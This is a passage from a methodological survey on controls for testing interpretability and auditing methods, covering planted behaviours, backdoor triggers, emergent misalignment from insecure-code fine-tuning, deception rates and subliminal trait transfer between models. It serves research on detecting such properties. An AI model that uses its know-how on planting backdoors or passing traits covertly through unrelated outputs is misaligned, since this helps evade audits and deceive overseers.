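The retrained models of every size gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Bias also fell on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the benchmark was unstable.

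Replacing "he" with "she" throughout also makes "she" more common overall, which is a second change to the data. A later experiment in *Rewriting History* swapped pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Bias fell for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions, whereas a general preference for "she" should have increased it for the female-stereotyped ones.

### Hubble: inserting text throughout pretraining

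In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained both the treated models and their controls from scratch, using about 200,000 hours of processor time. They trained the controls, called standard models, on a filtered English web corpus, and the treated models, called perturbed models, on the same corpus with book passages, biographies, chat logs, paraphrased sentences and benchmark test questions added. The core set has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus length (100 or 500 billion tokens) and condition (standard or perturbed).

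Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the corpus, that matched the texts they planned to add. Otherwise the standard models would have been trained on some of these texts too. They then randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (smaller datasets used only powers of 16). For each copy, they picked a training sequence, which consists of documents joined end to end, and inserted the copy between two documents. They then restored the sequence to its original length without cutting the inserted text. No sequence received more than one copy, and the remaining text stayed in nearly the same order as in the standard run. The copies made up 0.08 per cent of the shorter corpus and 0.016 per cent of the longer one, and the models trained with them did no worse than the standard models on general tests.

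The random assignment provides two kinds of control. A researcher can compare a perturbed model with the standard model on a biography that only the perturbed model was trained on. Within the perturbed model, she can also compare the biographies it was trained on with those that received zero copies. The second comparison is valuable because the core set has only one model for each combination, but she can use many randomly assigned texts to estimate the effect of the copies on that model.

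However, training on the inserted texts can also affect how a model performs on texts with zero copies. After training on some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the perturbed models did worse on WinoGrande questions they had not read. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with the standard model. To check whether the different kinds of inserted text interfered with each other, Wei and colleagues also trained three smaller models, each with only one group of texts (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each model behaved like the one trained on all three groups when tested on its own group.

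Models learned an inserted text better when the corpus contained more copies of it. Wei and colleagues tried to tell inserted book passages from passages with zero copies by the probability that the largest perturbed model assigned to them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.54 for passages inserted once, 0.73 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 256. The same number of copies generally had less effect in the longer corpus. Six further models received the insertions during only part of training. Texts inserted only in the first quarter had left no measurable memory by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than texts spread over the whole run.

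### Checking that the planting worked

The two rates that Wang and colleagues used for the arthritis bias, r and r_c, are averages over prompts. If Y(x) is the set of responses to a prompt x that show the planted behaviour, the expression rate of a model M is

r(M) = E_{x∼D_trig}[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}],

where D_trig is the distribution of prompts containing the trigger, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over matched prompts with the trigger removed, D_cf, gives r_c(M). Averaging over ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with the trigger, D_ord, gives the leakage:

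ℓ(M) = E_{x∼D_ord}[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}].

Tests on image classifiers use a similar rate called the spurious score. A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Such a model might also mention submarines when asked about merchant shipping, which would raise r_c, but never mention them in a recipe.

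Leakage averaged 0.14 per cent across the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained, and never exceeded 1 per cent. Models without a planted behaviour scored 0.02 per cent. Models given the behaviour only as an instruction in the prompt leaked up to 12.5 per cent. Rates below 1 per cent take many tests to measure.

The control needs the same checks, because a model may show the behaviour without anyone having planted it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 13 datasets of bad answers, such as insecure code and false advice. Before this training, the models already behaved deceptively 40 to 70 per cent of the time on the deception test. A rate of 70 per cent afterwards would be little evidence that the training had caused the deception unless it was compared with the earlier rate.

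One of the eight, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed at all. Even after training on hallucinated answers it hallucinated no more than before, and training on sycophantic answers did not make it more sycophantic. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters reached too little of its unusual architecture. (They could test this only roughly, on 23 and 71 questions, because the other questions overlapped with the training topics.)

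Models that express the planted property equally often may still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues show two models that both repeat planted falsehoods about cake baking about 71 per cent of the time, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other gets stuck repeating itself. Tests of general ability catch this kind of damage. Szablewski and colleagues found that models matched on expression can also differ greatly in how easily interpretability methods find the behaviour.

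### When only the successes remain

Discarding treated models that fail these checks can make the remaining ones a poor match for the controls. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, which makes some models behave badly on unrelated topics. They trained each with two seeds, and also trained a secure-code version for comparison. The bad behaviour appeared in 7 of the 24 insecure-code models, 5 of which had more than 200 billion parameters. If a researcher tested a detector on those 7 models and all 24 secure-code controls, most of the treated models would be very large and most of the controls much smaller, so the detector could do well by responding to size. Dropping the matching control whenever a treated model fails restores the balance, but the result then applies only to the kind of model in which the planting works.

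Selection also changes what the detection rate means. Suppose 10 of 20 treated models pass the cut-off, and a method flags 9 of them but only 2 of the 10 that fail. Its detection rate is 90 per cent among the successes and 55 per cent overall. Medical trials have the same difficulty when some patients don't take the drug, because the effect of prescribing it differs from the effect of taking it. Dividing the average effect over all models by the share that learned the property gives the effect on successful models only if the failures score the same as controls. They may score differently, because a failed model has still trained on the planted data and the method may detect traces of those data even though the behaviour never appeared.

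Experimenters can also tune the training until the behaviour is strong enough, as Szablewski and colleagues did by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. A sham-trained control then has to use the final settings, because a control trained with the initial settings would also differ from the treated model in how it was tuned.

### What each control removes

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model on conversations about kitchens so that it recommends a fictitious brand of kettle. An investigator sees an interpretability method's output and guesses the planted behaviour. A judge who knows the behaviour accepts or rejects each guess, and the score is the share of guesses accepted. The treated model scores 0.60. The researcher then runs the same procedure, with the same judge, on three controls.

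| Control | Further training | Score | Treated minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Sham-trained | Equally many conversations on general subjects | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Matched on topic and format | The same kitchen questions, with answers that recommend no brand | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The full difference of 0.55 has three parts. Fine-tuning of any kind adds 0.20, the difference between the ancestor and the sham-trained control. The topic and format add another 0.20, the difference between the sham-trained control and the matched control. The property adds the remaining 0.15. The method probably brings up kettles for any model trained on conversations about kitchens, and with luck an investigator can guess the rest. If the researcher had compared the treated model only with its ancestor, she would have attributed nearly four times the actual effect to the property.

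The closer control leaves a smaller difference to measure, so the researcher needs more training runs. If each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between one treated model and one control has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A difference of 0.55 is far larger than that, but 0.15 is only about twice as large. A control can also be too close to the treated model. If the matched answers sometimes recommended a real brand of kettle, the control would learn part of the property, and subtracting its score would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

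A sibling has the same ancestor and recipe as the treated model but a different planted property, such as always advising users to boil their water twice. Both models have learned an odd habit, so a method that detects only oddity will give similar results for both. Siblings are therefore useful for testing whether a method identifies the right property. In AuditBench, a model with one of the 14 behaviours can be compared with siblings that have the other 13. Siblings cannot be used to measure false alarms on normal models, because every sibling has a planted property.

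### The controls for insecure code

The choice of controls shaped the conclusion of Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the data framed as educational. The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The educational control contains the same vulnerable code but does not suggest that the assistant is slipping it to an unsuspecting user, so Betley and colleagues looked for the explanation in the apparent intention behind the code.

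The two controls therefore define different properties. Subtracting the secure model's score from the insecure model's measures the effect of the security holes together with the intention they suggest. Subtracting the educational model's score instead measures the effect of the intention alone. Neither control necessarily scores zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the educational framing removes most of the effect, and describes the control as "a graded quantity, not a floor". Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the difference between the insecure and secure models, because almost any narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour somewhat.

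How much the choice of control matters depends on the model and the measure. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compares the ancestor, a secure-code model and an insecure-code model in four model families. A language model scored their answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behavior. For GPT-4.1, the ancestor scored 93.3, the secure-code model 93.6 and the insecure-code model 41.9, so comparing the insecure-code model with either of the others gives nearly the same estimate. For Qwen3, the scores were 93.1, 82.1 and 61.0. The insecure-code model scored 32.1 points below the ancestor, but the secure-code model also scored 11.0 points below it, so about a third of the drop comes from fine-tuning on code.

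Costa and Vicente also asked the models to answer questionnaires in the role of various people, and measured how stable the answers were when they repeated a question. Stability fell by an average of 75 per cent in the insecure models and 60 per cent in the secure ones. The secure control therefore showed most of the average change, but it almost entirely lacked the most distinctive part, which was extreme variation between answers to the same question. GPT-4o's highest and lowest answers differed by four points or more (on a scale from 0 to 5) in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, and in only 2 after secure training.

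Domingues and colleagues tried to match their controls more closely. For 12 of their 13 datasets, the control trained on the same prompts as the treated model, with good answers in place of bad ones. They expressed each change in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible from the ancestor's rate. The treated models averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023. One control, trained on secure code, reached 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. Secure code was the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues treat this as a possible confound, because part of the apparent effect of insecure code on that model may come from training on code in general.

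Training on good answers changes the control models too. On deception, the treated models averaged 0.429 and the controls −0.114, which means that the good answers made the controls less deceptive than their ancestors. This improvement accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 difference between the two groups. The difference correctly measures the effect of bad answers compared with good ones, but it overstates how far the bad answers moved the treated models from where they started.

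The choice of test prompts can also change the size of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20 per cent on the original study's eight best-known questions, which its researchers had selected for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. It looked well behaved in standard tests, but it gave misaligned answers ten times as often when the prompt resembled the original coding task, though still only 0.41 per cent of the time. To show that a control lacks a property, experimenters should therefore test it in the context where the treated model learned that property.

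### Starting from the same weights

Methods that compare activations need both models to start from the same weights. If a network has two hidden units whose activations on some input are (3, 1), swapping the units, along with all their connections, changes the activations to (1, 3) without changing the function the network computes. Subtracting the new activations from the old still gives (2, −2). Two networks trained from different random weights differ in this arbitrary way throughout, so subtracting their activations mostly shows how each happened to arrange its units.

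Fine-tuning usually makes fairly small changes to a model's weights. If the starting weights are θ₀ and fine-tuning changes them by δ, the activations on an input are approximately h(θ₀) + Kδ, where K contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. Subtracting the ancestor's activations, h(θ₀), leaves Kδ, the effect of the further training. Let δ₁ and δ₀ be the weight changes in the treated model and a sham-trained control. Subtracting the control's activations from the treated model's leaves K(δ₁ − δ₀), so the effects common to both kinds of training cancel out.

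A shared starting point also carries a risk that Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which is that one model can pick up a trait by training on another's seemingly unrelated outputs. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher model is told that it loves owls and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained from the same base model on only those numbers often names owls when asked about animals.

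*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen by looking at the weights. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εu, where u is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the change that gave the teacher its preference. If training on the teacher's data changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·u.

If δ·u is positive and the step is small enough, this is negative and the student moves closer. To see why we might expect δ·u to be positive, suppose the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's. The outputs initially differ by about εJu, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The step is then proportional to ηεJᵀJu, and its dot product with u is proportional to ηε‖Ju‖², which can't be negative. The argument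 doesn't depend on what the training data are about, but it requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights and stay close to them. It also doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the preference.

Under this explanation, subliminal learning might require shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small language models by comparing students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on numbers from the unbiased base model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19 per cent did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Sharing the starting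 weights is therefore not necessary, though it made the transfer far stronger in this experiment. When students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for some published models that were supposed to have different initial weights but had started from the same ones.

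If the treated model writes the text for the sham-trained control, the control may acquire the planted property even after the experimenter has removed every mention of it. Subtracting the control's result from the treated model's would then hide a real effect. Szablewski and colleagues used different base models for teachers and students to avoid subliminal learning. This should help, but Tang and colleagues' evidence suggests it may not eliminate the risk. It is safer to have a model without the property write the control's data. In one set of experiments, Tang and colleagues used a placebo teacher, which came from the same base model as the biased teacher and had trained on documents that never mentioned animals. The control students learned from this teacher under the same settings as the treated students, but had no planted preference to inherit.

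## Tests of methods that highlight parts of an input

Paired training is well suited to testing heat maps because the experimenter decides which pixels carry the planted property and can then measure how much of a map's highlighting falls on them. Four studies from 2019 to 2022 developed this approach, partly by criticizing one another's designs.

### The same pictures with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images of each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network, f_o, to classify the object and another, f_s, to classify the scene in the same images. Every object appeared equally often in every scene,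 so the object did not help predict the scene.

To check which part of the image each network used, Yang and Kim removed the objects. The accuracy of f_o fell to 9.7 per cent, about chance for ten classes, while that of f_s rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. When they replaced the scenery with plain grey instead, f_s scored 9.8 per cent and f_o scored 93.1 per cent.

A good attribution method should therefore give the pasted object more weight in f_o than in f_s. Yang and Kim scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and calculated G_c(f, X), the average score of the pixels in region c over the images in X that the network f classified correctly. The model contrast score is

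MCS = G_c(f₁, X) − G_c(f₂, X),

where f₁ is the network to which the region matters more. The subtraction is needed because a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would look perfect if the test only asked for low scores on the object in f_s. Its contrast score is zero.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which doesn't produce a map, scored highest. It finds a direction in a network's activations that separates, for example, images of dogs from images without dogs, and measures how sensitive the network's answer is to a change in that direction. GradCAM scored slightly lower, followed by SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

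This main comparison is loose because f_o and f_s were trained on the same images but for entirely different tasks. One learned to tell dogs from backpacks and the other to tell bedrooms from bamboo forests, so their maps could differ for many reasons besides how important a dog is to each model. A method might detect a difference this large and still miss a watermark. Yang and Kim describe BAM as an easy test. A method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a method works on real images.

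Their second experiment kept the task fixed. They trained ten scene classifiers and varied how many of the ten scene classes had a dog in every image. Bamboo forests always had one, so if no other class did, a dog identified the scene as a bamboo forest. The network trained with dogs in all ten classes is a good control, because its training images contained many dogs but the dogs didn't help distinguish the scenes. TCAV and GradCAM gave the dog less weight as more classes included it. The other methods' results changed much less, and guided backpropagation, which had also hardly responded to randomised weights, outlined the dog for every network.

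Yang and Kim compared these changes with the accuracy each network lost on bamboo forests when they removed the dog. The loss seems to fall abruptly as more classes have dogs. It was between 14 and 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs, and at most 2 points when seven or more did. A method could therefore correlate well with the loss just by separating these two groups of networks. There was also only one network per setting, so the drop might come at a different number of classes with other seeds.

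The ranking of methods depended on the measure. One alternative measure used only f_s. It compared a region's score when it contained an object with its score when it showed the original scenery, which should have been higher because the scenery mattered more to the network. GradCAM and the plain gradient most often ranked the two correctly, although the plain gradient had shown little contrast between f_o and f_s. For another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to an image barely changed the network's output. Apart from GradCAM and the plain gradient, most methods still gave the dog much more weight than the scenery it covered in over 80 per cent of images.

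### Making the mark the only useful clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argued in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that experiments like BAM did not establish what the networks relied on. A dog on plain grey looks unlike anything in the training set, so a scene classifier may fail on it simply because the image is unfamiliar. They also examined an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. They found that a network trained on it could reach high accuracy using the animal, the background or both, so a map that highlighted the animal could not be called wrong.

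They solved this by making the original picture a poor predictor of the label. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so a classifier that uses only the original picture can't expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). They then added a mark to the picture according to its new label. Any network that clearly beats the limit must be using the mark. At r = 0.5 the original picture gives no information about the label, and the chance of getting 95 per cent of 200 test images right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³.

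They also took care over which pixels count as the right answer. If only the positive class has a watermark, a network can answer "negative" because the watermark is missing, and a correct map would then highlight the empty place where it could have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a region F that covers every place where the mark could appear, and measured the share of the attribution inside it,

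Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i and the lower sum runs over the whole image. For a near-perfect network with r = 0.5, this should be close to 100 per cent whatever the size of F.

Researchers trained 100 networks from random weights to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. Each network's images had one of five marks: a watermark, a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of altered colour or a stripe of noise. For the 70 networks that reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, none of the five methods consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the correct regions. The best was SHAP, which approximates each feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. It placed 69 per cent of its attribution in the correct regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would have placed 40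 per cent there. The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

With r above 0.5 the original picture is useful too, and it is less obvious what a correct map looks like. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP approximates. Let M be the marked region, O the rest of the picture, and a(·) the accuracy the network could reach with only the features in brackets. The Shapley value of the marked region is

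v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)].

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are both 1. Guessing gives a(∅) = 0.5, and a(O) is at most r, so v(M) is at least ½(1.5 − r). The two regions' values add up to a(M ∪ O) − a(∅) = 0.5, so the marked region should receive at least 1.5 − r of the total attribution. When r is 0.8, for example, its share should be at least 70 per cent. In 120 further networks, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as the formula allows, but its attribution to the other marks showed no such trend.

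A test on text showed that a single training run can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles because the labels were otherwise random. The network's attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, and people often read them as measures of importance. Articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

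In a harder version, the articles in the first half of each review matched the label and those in the second half were decoys. The first network trained on these reviews put all its attention on the useful articles. Taken alone, this result would have supported treating attention as an explanation. Ten more runs, all over 97 per cent accurate, didn't repeat the pattern. Across the 11 networks, the useful articles received an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

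Rationale models did better. In these models, one part of the network selects some words and another part classifies the text using only those words. They selected almost only articles, although one of the two versions tested often chose decoys.

All of these networks depended on the mark, so the experiments provide much evidence about what methods miss but little about false alarms. The closest thing to a control was a comparison with earlier stages of the same training run, when the network relied less on the mark. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution as accuracy improved. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training other models that must use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it.

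### When the investigator doesn't know what to look for

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained proper controls and asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the problem might be. They planted spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with what the label means. In one task, networks assigned X-rays of hands to five age groups, and in the treated networks' training data every X-ray from the pre-puberty group had a hospital's tag, "MGH". Other networks trained on images with stripes or a blurred background, and two further tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each condition had five networks with different seeds.

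The spurious score was used to check whether the planting had worked. It is calculated on untagged images that a network does not assign to the pre-puberty group, and measures the share that the network moves to that group when the tag is added. The cut-offs mentioned earlier therefore refer to answers that the tag alone changed. A control had to score below 0.1 for all three marks and every class.

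Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. Below, E₁ is a treated network's map, E₀ is a control's map, and g is an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their three measures and a variant of the third draw on all four cells of the two-by-two design. The results for the hand X-rays follow.

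| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | E₁ with tag, g | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | E₁ and E₀, both without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | E₀ and E₁, both with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map | E₀ with tag, g | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

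A high value is good for the first measure and bad for the others. All four methods score reasonably well in the first row, but much of that has nothing to do with the treated network, because maps for a control that ignores the tag also look quite similar to the ideal map (last row). Subtracting the last row from the first removes guided backpropagation's clear lead, leaving 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation. For the photographs of dogs, the gradient's difference is negative (0.71 − 0.76), so the control's maps looked slightly more like the tag than the treated network's did.

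The cause-for-concern measure represents an investigator who has only untagged images. If the treated and control maps are very similar, the investigator will see nothing odd. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods did not reveal an unknown tag, but three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so those maps did differ. The table omits the similarity between two controls with different seeds. If that is also about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the tag. If it is 0.8, the maps contain a warning sign that somebody might learn to recognize, though an investigator with only one network would have no control map for comparison.

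Blur was harder to find even when the investigator knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal values were between 0.13 and 0.21. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes only if the investigator thought to test those concepts, and it couldn't detect reliance on the blur. Its scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine didn't distinguish treated networks from controls. Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, exposed the tag if the investigator started from a tagged X-ray.

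Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or just the predictions.

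| Median rating | Control, not warned | Treated, not warned | Control, warned | Treated, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the treated classifier. No group rejected it without a warning, but SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped a little. People with either one rated the treated classifier a point below the control, whereas people with only the predictions rated the two equally. The influential images seem to have made people a little more doubtful about both classifiers. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support many further conclusions.

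### What a classifier can read in an explanation

Cardozo and colleagues replied that these measures were hard to interpret, and tested them on invented heat maps. The "ideal" maps highlighted the mark for a treated network and the shape for a control, while the "random" maps were noise. The ideal and random maps scored 1.000 and 0.965 for known signal, 0.991 and 0.996 for cause for concern, and 0.990 and 0.996 for false alarm, so the measures barely distinguished the ideal maps from noise.

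Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of almost zero between random images, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy is probably due to scaling. The SSIM formula includes small constants to avoid dividing by zero, and when the values in two maps are small compared with those constants, the maps score as nearly identical whatever they show.

Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, comes from the guessing classifier described earlier, which has to tell the explanations of contaminated networks from those of clean ones. In theory the classifier's lowest possible loss, measured in bits, is

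1 − D_JS(P₁, P₀),

where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of explanations from contaminated and clean networks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this optimum, so the published score is simply the accuracy, with 50 per cent for guessing. Unlike SSIM, it means the same thing for every kind of explanation.

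The study compared integrated-gradients heat maps with influential training examples and with concept extraction, which reads properties such as shape from a network's activations. It used two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy on all images, and the second is for unmarked images from a class that never had a mark in training.

| Dataset and mark | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
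|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% / 59% | 89% / 86% | 72% / 58% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% / 69% | 88% / 83% | 71% / 60% |
| dSprites, noise | 72% / 61% | 80% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% / 100% | 68% / 62% | 60% / 56% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% / 100% | 87% / 84% | 72% / 64% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% / 98% | 70% / 65% | 57% / 57% |

The second figures are puzzling. Suppose the contaminated networks learned to associate a square in the corner with the label "heart", and the classifier is given a heat map for an ordinary oval with an empty corner. Cardozo and colleagues' ideal heat maps show reliance on the mark and nothing else. With these maps, the classifier was right on 49 per cent of such images, no better than guessing. With real heat maps, it was right on up to 100 per cent. Either the real maps show reliance on the mark where the ideal maps don't, or the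 classifier is detecting some other trace of training on contaminated data.

Zhou and colleagues' point about absence supports the first possibility. A network that has learned to associate the square with hearts can rule out "heart" because the corner is empty, and a correct map of the oval would then highlight the corner. This might explain the gap between the datasets. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's result by that pixel's difference from a baseline image, which is usually black. The dSprites images are white shapes on black, so with a black baseline an empty corner would score zero however much the network used it. The 3dshapes objects stand in front of coloured walls, so an empty corner can get a nonzero score.

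There is also evidence that contaminated training leaves another trace. A contaminated network could recognise one class by its mark, so it may have learned less about that class's shape and arranged its other features differently. Concept extraction ignores the corner on these images, yet it still beat guessing in every case. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can change how a network extracts features from unrelated classes. If so, the classifier partly recognises the side effects of contaminated training. This is hard to rule out because the clean networks trained on data without the mark, so they differed from the contaminated ones in both exposure to the mark and reliance on it.

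A control like the one for the teapots, with the same number of marks spread randomly across all classes, would help settle the question. If networks trained with this control were still classified as contaminated, the classifier would be detecting exposure to the mark. Covering the corner of every heat map would test the explanation based on absence.

The two studies are compatible, because even a classifier that did detect reliance would not be in the same position as Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants. Each classifier was trained and tested on networks with the same mark, so the mark was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to the situation of someone who has a new network and no idea what is wrong with it.

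### Later benchmarks

Later work has paid more attention to whether the network uses the feature the experimenters intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a test that expected both to be highlighted would have penalised a method for correctly ignoring the centre. They then set a network's weights by hand so that every relevant pixel counts equally. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used backdoored models instead, and warned that a method's score also depends on how the experimenter processes the attribution map and which of the model's outputs the method explains.

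*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides both hand-built and trained networks, each designed to test one kind of behaviour. In a test where a second feature can cancel the effect of the first, integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes a gradient to zero all at once, while the trained networks spread the cancellation over many units. In another test, a method called DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 when it should have had none. The error came from a normalisation step in a popular software library rather than from DeepLIFT itself, and it fell to zero when that step was corrected.

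Their image test used paired training. One set of networks learned to recognise shapes from images in which each shape appeared equally often on every background, and the other from images in which certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. For convolutional networks, integrated gradients put 95 per cent of its attribution on the shape after balanced training and 53 per cent after unbalanced training. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the figures were 68 and 49 per cent. The smaller contrast could mean that the method works less well on transformers, or that the balanced transformers used the background more, or the unbalanced ones used it less, than the corresponding convolutional networks did. Distinguishing these explanations would require a behavioural check such as the spurious score.

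Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and both did so every time. One kept its ability at school mathematics (50.8 per cent, compared with 49.8 for the model it was fine-tuned from), while the other, trained more aggressively, fell to 8.0 per cent. Lee and colleagues then measured how much attribution each method gave to the trigger relative to the other words. Integrated gradients scored close to zero on both models. Feature ablation, which removes a word and records the change in output, scored 1.00 on the damaged model and 0.08 on the intact one, so it would have looked perfect if they had tested only the damaged model.

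Another difficulty arises when either of two words is enough to produce the behaviour. If both are present, removing one changes nothing, so a method that removes words one at a time scores both as zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a word's effect over the orders in which the words can be added. Whichever word is added first raises the output by 1 and the other raises it by 0, so each scores ½. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules of this kind in six decision models and counted only cases in which the model followed the rule. When any one of several words was enough, about 64 to 66 per cent of the words ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method were real triggers, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.

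None of this helps when the mark is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the training images of a network meant to recognise sheep, then ran GradCAM on a test image the network had misclassified. The map couldn't show the patch, because the test image didn't have one. Tracing the error back to particular regions of the training images did reveal it. This fits Cardozo and colleagues' results for dSprites, where influential examples were much more informative than heat maps on images without the mark. Tracing an error this way requires access to the training data and, in this case, an error to start from.

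A method can also look for patterns across many explanations instead of leaving a person to judge them one by one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious sounds in the training data of audio classifiers and found that they had learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly identified three of these four but reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on the classifiers that had not learned a shortcut.

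## Backdoor detection with collections of clean and poisoned models

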